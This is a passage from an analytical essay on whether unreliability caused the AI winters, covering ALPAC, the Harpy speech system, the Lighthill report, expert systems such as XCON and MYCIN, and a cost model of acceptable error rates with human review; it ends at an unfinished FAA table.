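The committee also tested human review as a remedy. It asked 23 translators to translate one passage from Russian and to correct a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. The four fastest translators produced 34% less when they corrected the machine's text, while the four slowest produced 37% more. The Air Force's system, which relied on such corrections, took an average of 109 days to deliver a document, although most of the delay came from correction, production and queues rather than the computer.

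ALPAC's case against machine translation centred on both its errors and the lack of need for it. One government service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in a typical month. The committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to spend large sums on mechanising a small trade whose workers were already badly paid. It added that it might have felt differently if there had been a pressing need, so the same error rate might have been acceptable if human translators had been scarce or expensive.

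Critics, including Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, have objected that the committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian and ignored commerce and industry. Hutchins also thinks it was unfair to compare the polished sentences of 1954 with the output of general-purpose systems, two of which were still experimental. But the comparison does help explain why the 1954 demonstration gave the sponsors almost no evidence of reliability, even though it showed a capability. The program produced more readable English than its successors did ten years later because it only had to handle sentences chosen for it.

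Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, notes that scientists at Oak Ridge and Euratom, two nuclear research organisations, preferred machine translation when they had the choice. Specialists can often guess what a garbled sentence in their own field must mean, so they may tolerate more errors than other readers. ALPAC's formula also implies that giving such users uncorrected output saved money if 17 or fewer people read it.

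The report's effect was severe but not immediate everywhere. Hutchins says it ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. But projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had closed before it appeared, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Other projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), in Science, named Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few institutions that still had projects.

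The committee concluded that machine translation was not worth buying, but it still thought the science behind it deserved support. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, which uses computers to study how language works. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation and related work, which ALPAC estimated at roughly $2 million a year.

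### Speech understanding

In 1971, ARPA (later DARPA), the American military's research agency, began a five-year programme to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. Unlike the sponsors of machine translation, it set numerical targets at the start, which a study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University had drawn up. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, compared the targets with the results in his *Review of the ARPA Speech Understanding Project* (1977). The most successful system was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon.

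| Requirement | Target in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Five |
| Sentences misunderstood | Fewer than 10% | 5% |
| Computing | A few times real time on a computer running 100 million instructions a second | 28 million instructions per second of speech |

Harpy comfortably met the error target, but it relied on strict limits to what people could say. Its designers combined all the permitted sentences, with their likely pronunciations, into one large network. When someone spoke, the program searched for the path that best matched the sound, dropping unpromising paths along the way. A sentence outside the network had no correct path, so the program could not understand it however clearly the person spoke.

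Harpy had to choose among about 33 possible words, on average, at each point in a sentence. A system built by the company Bolt Beranek and Newman allowed more varied sentences, with about 196 possible words at each point, and it misunderstood 56% of the sentences. Harpy's 5% error rate was therefore for an easy version of the task. Nobody had shown that a system could keep errors that low when people spoke more freely.

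The final tests of Harpy took place in 1976, at the end of the programme's planned five years. Popular histories often say that the agency cancelled the programme in 1974, but that cannot be right for the programme as a whole. After the tests, the agency declined to pay for a second programme, two years after the usual starting date of the first winter.

The reasons for the decision are less certain than its date. A common explanation is that officials had hoped for a system a pilot could talk to and were disappointed by one that accepted only a fixed set of sentence patterns. Speed was also a problem. A typical research computer of the time ran perhaps 400,000 instructions a second, so Harpy would have needed about three and a half minutes to process three seconds of speech.

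Errors could still have contributed. At a 5% error rate, a pilot who gave 20 commands would have a 36% chance that the system understood all of them, assuming that mistakes were independent. A target that was reasonable for research could be far too loose for a cockpit. But this explanation differs from the claim that the technology was less reliable than its developers had promised. Harpy was more accurate than the agency had asked for, and the funding still ended.

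### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to assess the state of AI. Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI. If he is right, the council wanted to cut funding before Lighthill had assessed the field.

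In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, or practical tasks such as controlling industrial machinery. C was research that used computers to study the brain and nervous system. B was a bridge between the two and consisted largely of building robots. Progress in A and C had disappointed Lighthill, but he still supported them. He thought researchers had achieved too little in B to justify continuing it. Michie's laboratory, which had built a robot that could assemble toys from a heap of parts, worked mainly in B.

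He thought a major reason for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, and its program tests a million sequences of actions a second. A plan of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, which the program can test in a tenth of a second. A plan of ten steps has ten billion and takes nearly three hours. Fifteen steps would take about 32 years, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time.

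A program can therefore do well on a small puzzle and be useless for a real task. Researchers reduced the problem with heuristics, rules of thumb that skip unpromising possibilities. But Lighthill thought the successful programs depended on knowledge that people had built into them about a particular problem, and he saw little sign of a general method.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in a 1974 review that Lighthill's categories left out AI itself. McCarthy regarded AI as the study of how any system can solve problems and reach goals, whether or not it resembles a brain or has an immediate industrial use. Lighthill's division allowed for this work only as a bridge between two other fields. McCarthy also objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, but he agreed that the field had serious faults.

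His first objection works well against the division into categories, since a science can have questions of its own. It is weaker against the funding decision, because a council can accept that a question is worth asking and still doubt that a particular laboratory will answer it. The second objection shows only that researchers understood the difficulty, not that they were close to overcoming it. Haigh notes that the new theory of computational complexity made the difficulty look deeper. Many central problems in AI turned out to belong to a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Researchers found methods that worked in some cases but not in others.

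Lighthill's complaint was partly about reliability, since the programs did not perform dependably when conditions changed. But he did not base his argument on error rates, and a program that runs out of time on a large problem is different from one that quickly gives a wrong answer. The Edinburgh robot first had to become capable of larger tasks, and making it more accurate with toys would not have saved it.

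In the usual account, British support for AI collapsed after the report and recovered only with the Alvey programme, a large government computing initiative that began in 1983. Haigh considers it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory led to wider cuts abroad. The United States had its own reasons to spend less on open-ended research.

### The demand for military usefulness

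American AI researchers had also made large promises. In 1960, Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to do any human job in an organisation. But ARPA's support did not depend on meeting such forecasts. According to Haigh, the agency funded well-connected groups without holding a formal competition or requiring them to deliver anything specific. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, had taught at MIT, funded it generously, went back to work there and later ran the office again. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford.

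This arrangement became harder to defend during the Vietnam War, when members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress passed the original amendment in 1969 as part of the military authorisation for the following fiscal year, and softened the wording in 1970. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, however, and other histories of AI often give the same year.

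The pressure outlasted the original wording. The agency, renamed DARPA in 1972, asked for a more direct military justification and attached more conditions to its grants. Responsibility for basic research moved increasingly to the National Science Foundation, which had previously provided much less money for computing research. Leading laboratories were especially vulnerable because they used large, expensive computers and had produced little that a company would buy.

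The amendment required research to have a clear military function, regardless of its error rate. A program that often confused tanks with lorries could meet that requirement, while one that proved theorems without error could fail it if nobody could name a military use. The law may have made reliability more important indirectly, since officials who must justify research by its usefulness will ask whether the results work in the field. This could help explain the end of the speech programme, but errors would be a secondary cause, because officials had changed the purpose of the funding before they judged the programs against it.

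### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh doubts that these events were a winter, mainly because membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group nearly tripled between 1973 and mid-1978. By then, one in eleven members of the association belonged to the group. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and in 1979 American researchers founded an independent society for the field. Haigh suspects that counts of students and publications would also show steady growth, but he has not yet collected them.

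This growth does not rule out a shortage of money. If total funding for AI had stayed the same between 1973 and 1978, the amount per member would have fallen by almost two thirds, because the group nearly tripled in size. Joining a society is also cheap, so a programmer in a bank could join to read the newsletter without doing any research.

The podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with Haigh describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, alongside growth elsewhere. To show that money from elsewhere made up for the lost grants, Haigh would need the total spent on AI each year by governments, universities and companies.

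### Which cuts errors explain

Unreliability is a good explanation for the cuts to machine translation. The sponsors wanted translations they could use, ALPAC measured the mistakes, and correcting them cost about as much as hiring a translator. The low price of human translators also mattered a great deal. Errors explain at most part of the cuts to speech research, because Harpy met its error target but was slow and handled only a restricted set of sentences. Lighthill's main complaint was that methods failed to scale up, and the council may already have wanted to close the Edinburgh laboratory. Unreliability does not explain the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted research by its purpose.

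The timing also fits Eden's argument poorly. The clearest case of a cut caused by errors came in 1966, eight years before the usual date of the first winter, during what histories of AI often call a golden age. Agencies largely gave up on machine translation while ARPA continued to fund AI generously at MIT and Stanford. The episode shows that customers may abandon an application when its errors cost too much to correct, but it gives little support to the claim that they will then abandon the whole field.

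Grunewald's view, that funders left because AI produced no impressive results of any kind, fits Lighthill's criticisms better. But it does not easily explain why Harpy, an impressive result by the agency's own standard, failed to win further support.

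## Did unreliability end the expert-systems boom?

The second winter is a closer precedent for Eden's forecast than the first, because companies as well as governments were paying for AI. The companies spent mainly on expert systems, and by 1985 corporations around the world had spent more than a billion dollars on AI. By the early 1990s, most of the early systems were out of use and many of the companies that supplied the tools had failed. Errors were seldom the direct reason, but keeping the systems accurate took constant work, which many owners did not keep up.

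### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its hand-written rules, each in if-then form, in a knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to the facts of a case. Each conclusion becomes a new fact, which may bring further rules into play. A company that sells computers might use these three rules:

- If an order includes a disk drive, add a controller for the drive.
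- If the main cabinet has no room for the controller, add a second cabinet.
- If the order has a second cabinet, add a cable to connect the two.

If a customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose cabinet is full, the first rule adds a controller. The second rule then adds a cabinet for the controller, and the third adds a cable because of the new cabinet. The order now includes everything the drive needs. The program can list the rules it used, so an engineer can check each step. Eden's complaint that nobody can find out why a neural network gave a particular answer does not apply to a system like this.

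If the company starts selling a drive with a built-in controller and nobody updates the rules, the first rule still applies, and the customer receives a controller, a cabinet and a cable that the computer doesn't need. The program gives no warning because it contains no general knowledge of what a controller is for. A clerk who had never seen the new drive might have asked why it came with two controllers. Engineers call such a system brittle, meaning that it works well on the cases its developers foresaw but can fail badly on others.

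These errors are at least consistent. The program gets every order for the new drive wrong, so someone will probably notice and write a fourth rule. But someone has to keep doing this as long as the company keeps changing its products.

### XCON and the spread of expert systems

The best-known commercial expert system did a job much like the one in the example. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon, who spoke at the 1984 panel, wrote it for Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold VAX computers in a great many combinations of parts. He called it R1, and Digital called it XCON. The program worked out what to add to a customer's order, or replace in it, to make it complete and consistent, as McDermott (1981) explained in *R1*. It then drew diagrams of how the parts, typically about 90, fitted together. Digital's manufacturing organisation used the program regularly from January 1980.

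A common estimate of the savings is $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year on average, but Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts them at $25 million a year by 1986. Both could be right if the savings rose steeply towards the end, but it is unclear how Digital calculated either figure. It is safer to conclude only that XCON saved the company millions of dollars a year.

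According to Middlesex University, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95% to 98%. If those rates held throughout, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders contained a mistake. XCON therefore fell short of two nines (99%) but was still worth having. One likely reason is that its mistakes were fairly harmless, since a person assembling a computer would probably notice a missing cable. This is a good example of Grunewald's premise 7, that people will use AI for valuable tasks before it is highly reliable if mistakes do little harm.

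Other companies wanted similar savings. They spent most of their AI money on in-house departments, and an industry grew up to supply them. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold software for building expert systems, while Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers preferred. In 1983 some consultants advised most organisations to try only small experimental systems, but by 1987 they were warning clients that the chance to gain an advantage over competitors would not last long.

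It is harder to tell how many of the systems people used. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) described a system that turned astronomers' descriptions of their observations into detailed plans for the telescope. They called it one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems that had ever become operational. But *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 in use. Of the papers it covered, 97% had appeared since 1986, so many systems may have entered service late in the decade. The survey also relied on published accounts, and people are more likely to write about a system that works.

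*The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organisations rather than relying on published successes. It found that they used expert systems very little, and often for routine work.

### MYCIN and its rivals at the bedside

Medicine is a better test of whether expert systems could do important work, because a wrong prescription can kill. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers developed MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing.

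*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer program.

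| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 44.4 on average (55.5%) | 0 for three of them, 1 each for two |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

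MYCIN had the highest rating of the ten prescribers, but it beat the best faculty member by only 52 to 50. The judges also disagreed with one another, so a 65% rating does not mean that the other 35% of MYCIN's advice was wrong. For one case of bacterial meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges chose penicillin alone. The other four also wanted a second drug until a laboratory had identified the organism, so they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

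Ten cases are also too few to establish reliability. A system that missed a treatable infection in one case out of four would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten cases without a miss. Yu and colleagues acknowledged the small number but reported that tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed MYCIN's competence. The blinded trial is good evidence that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists at this task, but much weaker evidence of how often it would have made a dangerous mistake.

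Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its builders blamed "mundane reasons" that had little to do with the quality of its decisions. Most physicians were satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the computer was busy, a consultation could take half an hour to an hour. The builders had also lost interest in testing a design whose weaknesses they now understood, and they struggled to get money to extend the knowledge base.

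They applied these lessons to ONCOCIN, a program that helped doctors manage chemotherapy. Using it took only five to seven minutes and replaced a form that doctors would otherwise fill in by hand. Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. This fits the view that inconvenience had kept MYCIN out of the hospital. But ONCOCIN also had an easier task, because the clinic already had written treatment plans that the programmers could turn into rules.

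MYCIN also became less reliable after its builders stopped working on it in late 1978. Over the next five years, drug companies introduced antibiotics that changed the best treatment for several common infections. MYCIN's rules did not cover these drugs, so a program that had matched specialists in 1979 could give outdated advice a few years later.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built a broader program, INTERNIST-I, which covered all of internal medicine. Its profiles of more than 500 diseases had taken 15 person-years to compile. The program gave a disease points for each of the patient's symptoms and test results that the disease could explain, and subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for findings the disease left unexplained. It then compared the leading disease with others that could explain the same findings, and accepted the leader if it was at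 least 90 points ahead.

In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on 19 difficult cases from the 1969 New England Journal of Medicine. The patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. They compared the program with the hospital's clinicians and with the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal.

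| Result | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, out of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed diagnoses | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program missed only three more diagnoses than the hospital's own doctors and proposed slightly fewer wrong ones. But Miller and colleagues concluded that it was "not sufficiently reliable for clinical applications", partly because of the kind of mistakes it made. It could not reason about where organs lie or about the order of events. In one case it could not tell which organ was pressing on the patient's stomach, so it diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis. Six times it attributed a finding to the wrong cause, and it could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it.

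The test was also easier than hospital work. The researchers looked at 42 cases and left out 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program's knowledge base. They thought including these cases would be unfair, since the program could not reach a diagnosis it did not contain. In a hospital, patients would have arrived with those diseases, and nobody would have known in advance which cases to keep away from the program.

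INTERNIST-I is the clearest example of an expert system that was too unreliable for important work. But it was a research project, and its builders concluded this themselves in 1982, while the boom was still growing. Companies still invested in systems for narrower tasks after that.

### The cost of keeping XCON accurate

XCON had a problem similar to MYCIN's, but Digital could afford to keep updating it. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that the program had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it had become harder and harder to change. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

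A large rule base is hard to change because the rules affect one another. In the disk-drive example, someone who changes the first rule must also think about the cabinet and the cable. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million possible pairs. The rules in most pairs do not interact, but an engineer has to find the ones that do. A correction for one order may also introduce an error into another.

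Digital thus had to keep paying to maintain XCON's 95% to 98% accuracy. If the company had stopped updating the rules, orders for older machines might still have been correct, but XCON would have had no rules for new parts. A system that saved millions of dollars a year could pay for a maintenance team, but one that saved $50,000 a year could not pay for even one experienced engineer. This may be why companies found XCON's success hard to repeat on smaller tasks.

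### What happened to the early systems

The best evidence about what happened to commercial expert systems comes from Grandon Gill's *Early Expert Systems* (MIS Quarterly, 1995). Gill traced many of the applications in a 1987 catalogue by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, but about a third continued to thrive.

Gill found that failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain why so many systems had such short lives. Four other problems mattered more:

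- The people who were supposed to use the system did not accept it.
- The company could not keep the developers who understood it.
- Nobody managed the change from building the system to maintaining it.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

This is strong evidence against the view that customers gave up on expert systems because they made too many errors. But a manager on the telephone may find it easier to blame a reorganisation than to admit that an expensive program gave bad advice, and a system that failed early may never have entered the catalogue. There were enough failures for the Journal of Systems and Software to devote a special issue to "Expert Systems That Failed" in October 1992.

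Some of the managerial problems could also involve errors. Developers of the time had found that users lost confidence in a program that kept giving wrong answers to the same kinds of question. If the only person who understood the rules took another job, nobody could correct those answers, and a system that had met its accuracy target when it was new might be unreliable two years later. A survey would then record a staffing problem, even though users had stopped trusting the program because of its mistakes.

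So errors may have played a larger part than Gill's conclusion suggests, but maintenance could have prevented them. Eden's premise 1 makes a different claim, that AI systems are too unreliable for important work in the first place. About a third of the systems were still thriving in 1992, which suggests that companies could keep them useful when they had enough reason to.

Customers' views were similar. In a review of 1989, the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies reported that companies had grown steadily more confident in the technology over the previous three years because they had built a few systems and found that they worked. Most of their computing departments remained sceptical, but new products that ran on ordinary mainframes had helped. A newsletter about expert systems had an interest in good news, but it described confident customers while many suppliers were in trouble.

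### Why the money went away

The suppliers' trouble began with hardware. Lisp machines were expensive, but in the early 1980s they ran AI programs much better than ordinary computers. By 1987, general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others offered a powerful alternative, and companies such as Lucid sold versions of Lisp for them. Some desktop computers from Apple and IBM could also run Lisp or simple rule-based programs. Customers no longer had a good reason to buy a specialised machine, and a market worth about half a billion dollars collapsed within a year. By the early 1990s, most of the commercial Lisp companies had failed, and Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the field.

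None of this required an expert system to make a mistake. A program that gave correct answers on a Lisp machine would give the same answers on a cheaper workstation. But cheaper hardware cannot fully explain the winter. If many companies had wanted to build expert systems and had lacked only an affordable computer, falling prices should have produced a second boom. Instead, according to Gill, a market that forecasters had expected to reach $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller, which would be about $400 million. This is compatible with the billion dollars that companies had spent on AI by 1985, because most of that money paid for their own departments.

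American military funding fell for a different reason. DARPA had begun the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. By 1985 the initiative had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took charge of the agency's computing office. He thought DARPA should fund the most promising technologies and did not believe AI was the next wave. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely, and new spending on AI under the initiative ended in 1988.

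His decision was based on his judgement of AI's prospects, not on a trial of error rates. The performance of existing projects may have influenced him, since neither an automated assistant for pilots nor a self-driving land vehicle ever reached the armed forces. People inside the programme also complained of poor communication and of difficulty in making the separate parts work together. These failures were partly technical, but they raised doubts about whether researchers could build a complete system at all, before the question of how reliable it would be.

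Japan's project ended in disappointment too. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry reportedly set aside $850 million for it in 1981. It wanted computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason as people do. The project had not achieved these goals by 1991, and it finished in June 1992. Its researchers were still too far from a machine that could converse for anyone to sensibly count its mistakes, let alone find that it made too many to sell.

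Fear of Japanese competition had helped to justify both Strategic Computing and Britain's Alvey programme. When the Japanese project ended and Japan no longer seemed likely to take the lead, supporters of AI in other countries may have lost one of their best arguments for public money, regardless of how well their systems worked.

### Useful AI under other names

One of DARPA's projects succeeded just as AI's reputation was falling. American forces used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, during the Gulf War of 1991 to help plan the movement of troops and supplies. Such planning is difficult because every delay affects other shipments. If a ship arrives two days late, planners may have to find new lorries, new storage space and a new date for the unit waiting for the cargo. DART could revise the plan much faster than people could by hand.

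DART's admirers credit it with saving billions of dollars and repaying everything DARPA had ever invested in AI. This is hard to verify because it requires estimating what the same operation would have cost without the program. But even a much smaller saving would make DART a counterexample to the idea that AI could not do important work during the winter. The work was important because a bad transport plan in a war could get people killed. Planners could inspect a proposed schedule before anyone acted on it, so errors were probably easier to tolerate than in a program that acted by itself.

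Such success did little for the field's reputation, because useful programs often stopped being called AI. IntelliCorp moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, a way of organising software that became standard in the industry. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a commentator's recollections of the period, says object-oriented programming was a better fit for the company's product. The author recalls that the usual demonstration of the product was what people would now call a simple business dashboard.

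Companies also continued to write if-then rules for decisions such as who qualifies for a loan, and sold the software as "business rules management". By 1993, engineers had built more programs to do the kind of work XCON did. One of them, PROSE, kept all of a company's product information in one place, so everyone who prepared an order used the same facts.

Some researchers also avoided the words "artificial intelligence" because they were afraid of looking like dreamers. They called their work informatics, machine learning or knowledge-based systems, which made it easier to get grants. This makes the winter harder to measure, because a count of grants for "artificial intelligence" would show a loss even if a laboratory had continued the same research under a new name. The failed companies and DARPA's cuts were real losses, but useful work probably declined less than the use of the term did.

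### A checklist for later periods

The two periods have enough in common to suggest what to look for in another one. Their answers in the table are broadly similar for the first five questions and different for the last four.

| Question | 1966–1974 | Late 1980s and early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Did forecasts run far ahead of results? | Yes. Dostert expected machine translation in important fields within five years | Yes. Forecasters expected a $4 billion market |
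| Did systems struggle outside the conditions their designers had planned for? | Yes, with new sentences and larger puzzles | Yes, with cases the rules did not cover |
| Could a few officials withdraw a large share of research money? | Yes, at the leading American laboratories | Yes, in military research |
| Did buyers have a cheaper alternative? | Yes, human translators | Yes, ordinary workstations in place of Lisp machines |
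| Did useful methods survive the cuts? | Yes, for example in speech recognition | Yes, often under other names |
| Had companies invested heavily? | No | Yes, more than $1 billion by 1985 |
| Did an industry of suppliers collapse? | No | Yes, the makers of Lisp machines |
| Did interest in AI fall? | Apparently not, judging by Haigh's membership figures | Yes |
| Did errors drive customers away? | Yes, in machine translation | Seldom directly, but the work of preventing them was a burden |

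These questions should not carry equal weight. Exaggerated forecasts are a poor warning sign, because people also make them about technologies that go on to succeed. A supplier's collapse is weak evidence about reliability unless its customers stopped using the technology altogether. Many buyers of Lisp machines, for example, had switched to cheaper computers.

An investigator would need to know why customers left before blaming a winter on unreliability. Gill's method is a good model. He found particular systems several years after companies introduced them and asked whether anyone still used them. A better study would also compare each system's error rate when it was new with its rate just before the company gave it up, and find out how much the company spent on maintenance in between.

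## How reliable must a system be for important work?

ALPAC calculated in 1966 that machine translation saved a little money if 17 people read a document but lost money if 18 did, even though the translation contained the same mistakes in both cases. The error rate a buyer can accept depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone is likely to catch it, so no single level of reliability makes a system good enough for all important work. Eden claims that little of the economy's value lies in work that can use answers that are 99% correct, which is a claim about how much harm the remaining mistakes do.

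### When an unreliable system is worth using

Suppose a correct result is worth *v* to a business, and an error that nobody catches costs it *L*. If a system fails on a share *e* of its tasks and costs almost nothing to run, the business gains an average of

(1 − *e*)*v* − *eL*

on each task. This is positive only if

*e* < *v*/(*v* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the reliability threshold for unchecked use, and it depends only on the ratio of *L* to *v*. If an error costs 20 times what a correct result is worth, a system meets the threshold only if it makes at most one error in 21 tasks. The table applies the formula to invented tasks, each with *v* = 50.

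| Task | Cost of an uncaught error | Highest error rate at which unchecked use pays |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a title for a memo | 5 | 91% |
| Drafting a small advertisement | 50 | 50% |
| Processing an invoice | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Checking a clause in a large contract | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Setting a safety limit in a factory | 10 million | 0.0005% |

The invoice example can illustrate what human review can do. If a system gets 5% of invoices wrong, then out of 1,000 invoices, the 950 correct ones bring in 47,500 and the 50 errors cost 50,000. The office loses 2,500, or 2.5 per invoice.

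Now suppose a reviewer checks every invoice for 10 each and catches 90% of the errors. A caught error earns nothing but does no harm. Five errors per 1,000 invoices get through, so the office gains 32.5 per invoice after paying the reviewer. The office could instead pay a person 30 per invoice to do the work without the system. If that person makes mistakes on 1% of invoices and nobody checks the work, the gain is 9.5 per invoice.

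| Arrangement | Uncaught errors per 1,000 invoices | Average gain per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 50 | −2.5 |
| System with a reviewer | 5 | 32.5 |
| Person alone | 10 | 9.5 |

The system fails five times as often as the person, but with a reviewer it is more profitable and safer than the person. The person would be the better choice if a check cost more than 33, or if the reviewer caught fewer than 44% of the errors. Machine translation was too expensive in the 1960s because correcting the output cost about as much as hiring a translator.

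Review also stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough. With these figures, if the system's error rate is below about 1.1%, a reviewer costs more than the errors they prevent, so the office should use the system alone. Between 1.1% and about 20% it should pay for review, and above 20% it should hire the person instead. A system that improved from 5% errors to 1% would raise the gain from 32.5 to 39.5 per invoice, partly because the office would no longer need the reviewer.

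A system could be easier to review if it indicated which answers were doubtful. Suppose the 20% of invoices with the lowest confidence scores contained 90% of the errors. Checking only those would cost an average of 2 per invoice and raise the gain to 36, more than checking every invoice would. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how well an AI agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, as part of what they call predictability. Their other dimensions of reliability are consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong.

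### What the calculation leaves out

The office can use the formula only if it knows the system's error rate, which is hard to measure when errors go unnoticed. Suppose the system gets 5% of invoices wrong but customers report only a tenth of the mistakes. The office will believe the error rate is 0.5% and that it gains about 45 per invoice, when it actually loses 2.5.

Unnoticed errors are easier to manage if someone can work out where they occur. *An AI Odyssey, Part 1*, a blog post about correctness in AI, gives the example of the Pentium processor of the 1990s, which got certain divisions wrong without any warning. The post points out that the faulty cases could at least be defined precisely. Once engineers knew about the fault, they could avoid those divisions. It is much harder to define which cases an AI model will get wrong.

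A reviewer's attention can also vary. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will typically fail to take the right action one time in ten. It accepts a failure rate of one in a hundred at best, and only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The invoice reviewer who catches 90% of errors is therefore about as reliable as HSE's typical operator.

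People may become less watchful as a system becomes more dependable. In a 1993 flight simulation by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, an automatic system monitored the engines while people did other tasks. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. In the invoice example, suppose the system improves from 5% errors to 1%, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 40% of them instead of 90%. Uncaught errors then rise from five to six per 1,000.

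Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two miss different things. Two reviewers who each catch 90% of errors will together catch 99% if their mistakes are independent. If both overlook the same well-written but false sentence, the second reviewer doesn't help catch it. The same problem arises when a company uses one AI model to check another that learned from similar data.

Errors that occur together can also do more damage than the same number spread out over time. An office with one uncaught error a day loses 1,000 a day and can plan for it. If a software update causes 200 errors in one afternoon, the office has to pay 200,000 at once and may go bankrupt, even though its yearly average is the same.

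Weak liability can encourage businesses to use systems that do more harm than good, because the business may not pay for the system's mistakes. Suppose customers bear 90% of the cost of each wrong invoice because they cannot prove who was responsible. The office loses only 100 per error, so its threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. At a 5% error rate, it gains an average of 42.5 per invoice while its customers lose 45.

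Someone who hires a lawyer also gets the protection of the lawyer's licence and insurance, and has someone to sue. A customer might reasonably refuse an AI system that made fewer mistakes than the lawyer but came with none of these protections.

The formula fails when the possible loss has no limit, because the acceptable error rate falls towards zero. *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, a forum post, argues that societies will depend on AI for so many vital functions that it must be more reliable than any earlier technology. The post calls a perfect track record necessary but insufficient, so no system could pass this test on its performance alone.

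One reply to the post suggests limiting the damage instead, as the designers of some nuclear reactors do. They build a floor under the reactor that spreads out molten fuel if every other defence fails. A company can similarly limit the size of payments an AI agent can make, or keep backups that the agent cannot delete. This reduces *L* without making the agent more accurate.

Severe failures also need separate attention because averages hide them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could otherwise score well.

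### The limits that engineers set

Aviation has some of the strictest limits on how often equipment may fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States, and its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), makes the limit depend on what the failure would do.

| Kind of failure | Effect on people other than the crew | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
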